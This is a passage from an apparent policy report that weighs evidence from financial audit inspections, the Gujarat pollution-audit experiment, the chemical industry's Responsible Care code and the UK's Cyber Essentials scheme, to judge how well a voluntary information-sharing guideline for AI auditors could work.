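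Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors open to PCAOB inspection with auditors that were not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed less earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother. This pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

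In this study, "access" means inspectors' access to the auditor's work, not the auditor's access to its client. The result therefore suggests that auditors do better work, or report more of what they find, when inspectors may check their work. *Blind Spots*, apparently an earlier version of the study, describes inspection access as "akin to the threat of inspection". An information-sharing guideline would not create that threat.

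Other studies also find that inspections improve audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used audit firms registered with the PCAOB. An auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies, beyond the effect of knowing that an inspection might come. The companies benefited even though the inspections were meant to protect American investors. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, conclude that inspections improved audits of internal controls by prompting auditors to correct deficiencies in their work.

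Lamoreaux's evidence is good but not experimental. Although the auditors looked alike beforehand, governments that kept inspectors out may have differed from the others in ways that mattered only later. The measures are also imperfect, because more warnings do not always mean better audits. An auditor that warned about every client would produce the most warnings, but many would be false alarms.

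For AI, the closest equivalent would be a professional body that could read an assurance provider's working papers. A confidentiality agreement that barred the provider from showing its files to anyone could prevent this, much as the foreign governments did. A guideline's model contract should therefore let an approved inspector see the files in confidence. The developer would have to trust one more outsider, but the inspector could read the files at the provider's office and take no copies.

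Inspections also need political support. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports cuts to the PCAOB's staff and resources and suggests that its inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors can have access to the facts and still report them inaccurately. The clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires yearly outside audits of plants that could pollute heavily. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

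The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. The reform made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Engineers from technical colleges went back to some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
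- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. According to independent measurements, 59% did. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they reported about 12% of all violations.

Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit. Honest mistakes would have scattered more widely, so this suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Some may never have taken a measurement. Either way, the plants had not hidden the smoke, so a duty to share more information would not have fixed the problem.

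Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change that came mainly from the dirtiest plants.

This is strong evidence that independence affects audit quality separately from access. If AI auditors reported only 12% of the problems they discovered, raising their chance of discovering a problem from 40% to 70% would raise audit quality only from about 5% to 8%. For the frank auditor in the earlier example, the same change raised audit quality from 36% to 63%.

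We can't tell from the experiment which part of the reform mattered most, because the treated plants received the whole package. The repeat measurements would be the easiest part for an AI guideline to adopt. A second team could recalculate a random fifth of the results from the supermarket's bias audit, using the same records and test account. The developer would need to keep the tested version available for a few months, which the guideline could recommend.

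Random assignment and central payment would be harder to arrange without a law, because a developer that expects a bad report can decline to join a voluntary pool, whereas Gujarat's plants already had to have an audit. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about whether a frontier model is safe, so the results apply best to AI audits with clear numerical tests.

Who pays the auditor may also matter outside Gujarat. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Buyers might have chosen to pay where they already expected violations, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it gives the supermarket a reason to hire its own auditor rather than rely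 on one paid by the software company.

### The chemical industry's code

A guideline without penalties also depends on companies choosing to follow it. The American chemical industry has a long record of voluntary self-regulation. After a gas leak at Bhopal, in India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a code called Responsible Care. Every member had to promise to follow it, including its rules on preventing pollution and accidents. In the code's early years, members largely assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

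In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and adjusted for its size and type of production. Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members'. Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

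Later research on pollution was also unfavorable to the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the code's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%, while pollution across the industry was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate depends on how well the statistical method accounts for companies' reasons for joining, but it does not support the idea that signing made companies cleaner.

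Yet the same two economists found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, a voluntary AI guideline may work well for shared templates and better record-keeping, which save developers time, but it would do less to make a developer reveal a fault that mainly harms job applicants.

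In the 2000s the association added outside certification of members' management systems. The findings above all use data from before that change, so they are evidence against a code without outside checks and do not show whether certification fixed its problems. The closest comparison is ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The study adjusted for the plants' earlier records, but managers who chose certification may still have been more committed to cutting pollution.

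Another weakness of Responsible Care was that outsiders often couldn't tell when a chemical company neglected the code. An information-sharing guideline could avoid this problem, because an auditor knows at once when a developer refuses a request, and the guideline can let auditors publish refusals. Without a record of what it shared, a developer could gain an unearned reputation just by announcing its support for the guideline, as a chemical company could by signing Responsible Care and doing little.

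### The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate

The British government has run a voluntary scheme called Cyber Essentials since 2014. Participating organisations adopt five basic protections against common attacks, such as installing security updates and controlling who can use administrator accounts. To get the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, and an outside body checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the organisation's systems.

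The scheme issued well over 150,000 certificates in its first decade. Each lasts a year, so the total counts many organisations several times. In the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024*, about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. Government backing alone has not made the certificate normal practice among British businesses, most of which are small.

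Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve sensitive or personal information. The requirement gives companies that want such work a reason to get certified, but does not affect companies that never sell to the government. No study appears to have compared similar suppliers with and without the requirement, so we don't know how many certificates it led to.

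Private companies can use their buying power to raise security standards. St James's Place, a wealth management company, required its network of more than 2,800 small partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus certification. It then reported 80% fewer security incidents. Because all the partners had to take part, the drop was not simply the result of careful firms volunteering. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved training or monitoring at the same time.

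Technical tests suggest that the scheme's controls are useful. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) examined 200 known vulnerabilities on networks typical of small companies and found that the controls fully or partly dealt with almost all of them. This result applies to properly installed controls and doesn't show how many certified companies keep them working all year.

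The government has also publicised a more striking figure, that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Much of this difference could reflect who chooses to get certified. In this invented example, the certificate has no effect at all:

| Group | Companies | Claims in a year | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, all careful | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Uncertified but careful | 100 | 1 | 1% |
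| Uncertified and careless | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The 900 uncertified companies make 81 claims, a rate of 9%. The rate for certified companies is therefore 89% lower, purely because no careless company applied. The example works only if careless companies are ten times as likely to claim as careful ones, and the real gap may be smaller. That doubt and the technical tests make it likely that the certificate prevents some attacks, but we can't tell from the claims figure how many.

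An AI guideline would face the same selection problem. Insurers that want to reward sharing should compare each developer's insurance claims before and after it adopted the guideline with those of similar developers that adopted it later.

The UK could still copy one feature of Cyber Essentials by letting buyers look up whether a company holds a certificate, which takes far less effort than reading an audit report. A certificate for information sharing would be less reliable, though, because a developer could cooperate fully with one auditor and obstruct the next. Buyers would learn more from a register of individual audits that showed whether each auditor received what it requested.

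### The missing comparison

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a voluntary information-sharing norm on audit quality. Such a study would be hard to do in company auditing because auditors have a legal right of access to information. Small British companies can often skip an audit, but if they choose to have one under the Companies Act, their auditor has the same right. Even these audits therefore don't give researchers a group of companies that shared information only because a guideline recommended it.

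Sustainability reports might offer a closer comparison. Many companies voluntarily hire outside firms to check their carbon emissions figures, often without the access rights that come with a financial audit. If a trade association published a list of records that its members should provide, researchers could count the errors the checkers found before and after, and see whether the number changed differently at similar companies outside the association. The researchers would also need to re-examine a random sample of the reports, because a fall in reported errors could mean either that the companies had made fewer errors or that the checkers had stopped looking for them.
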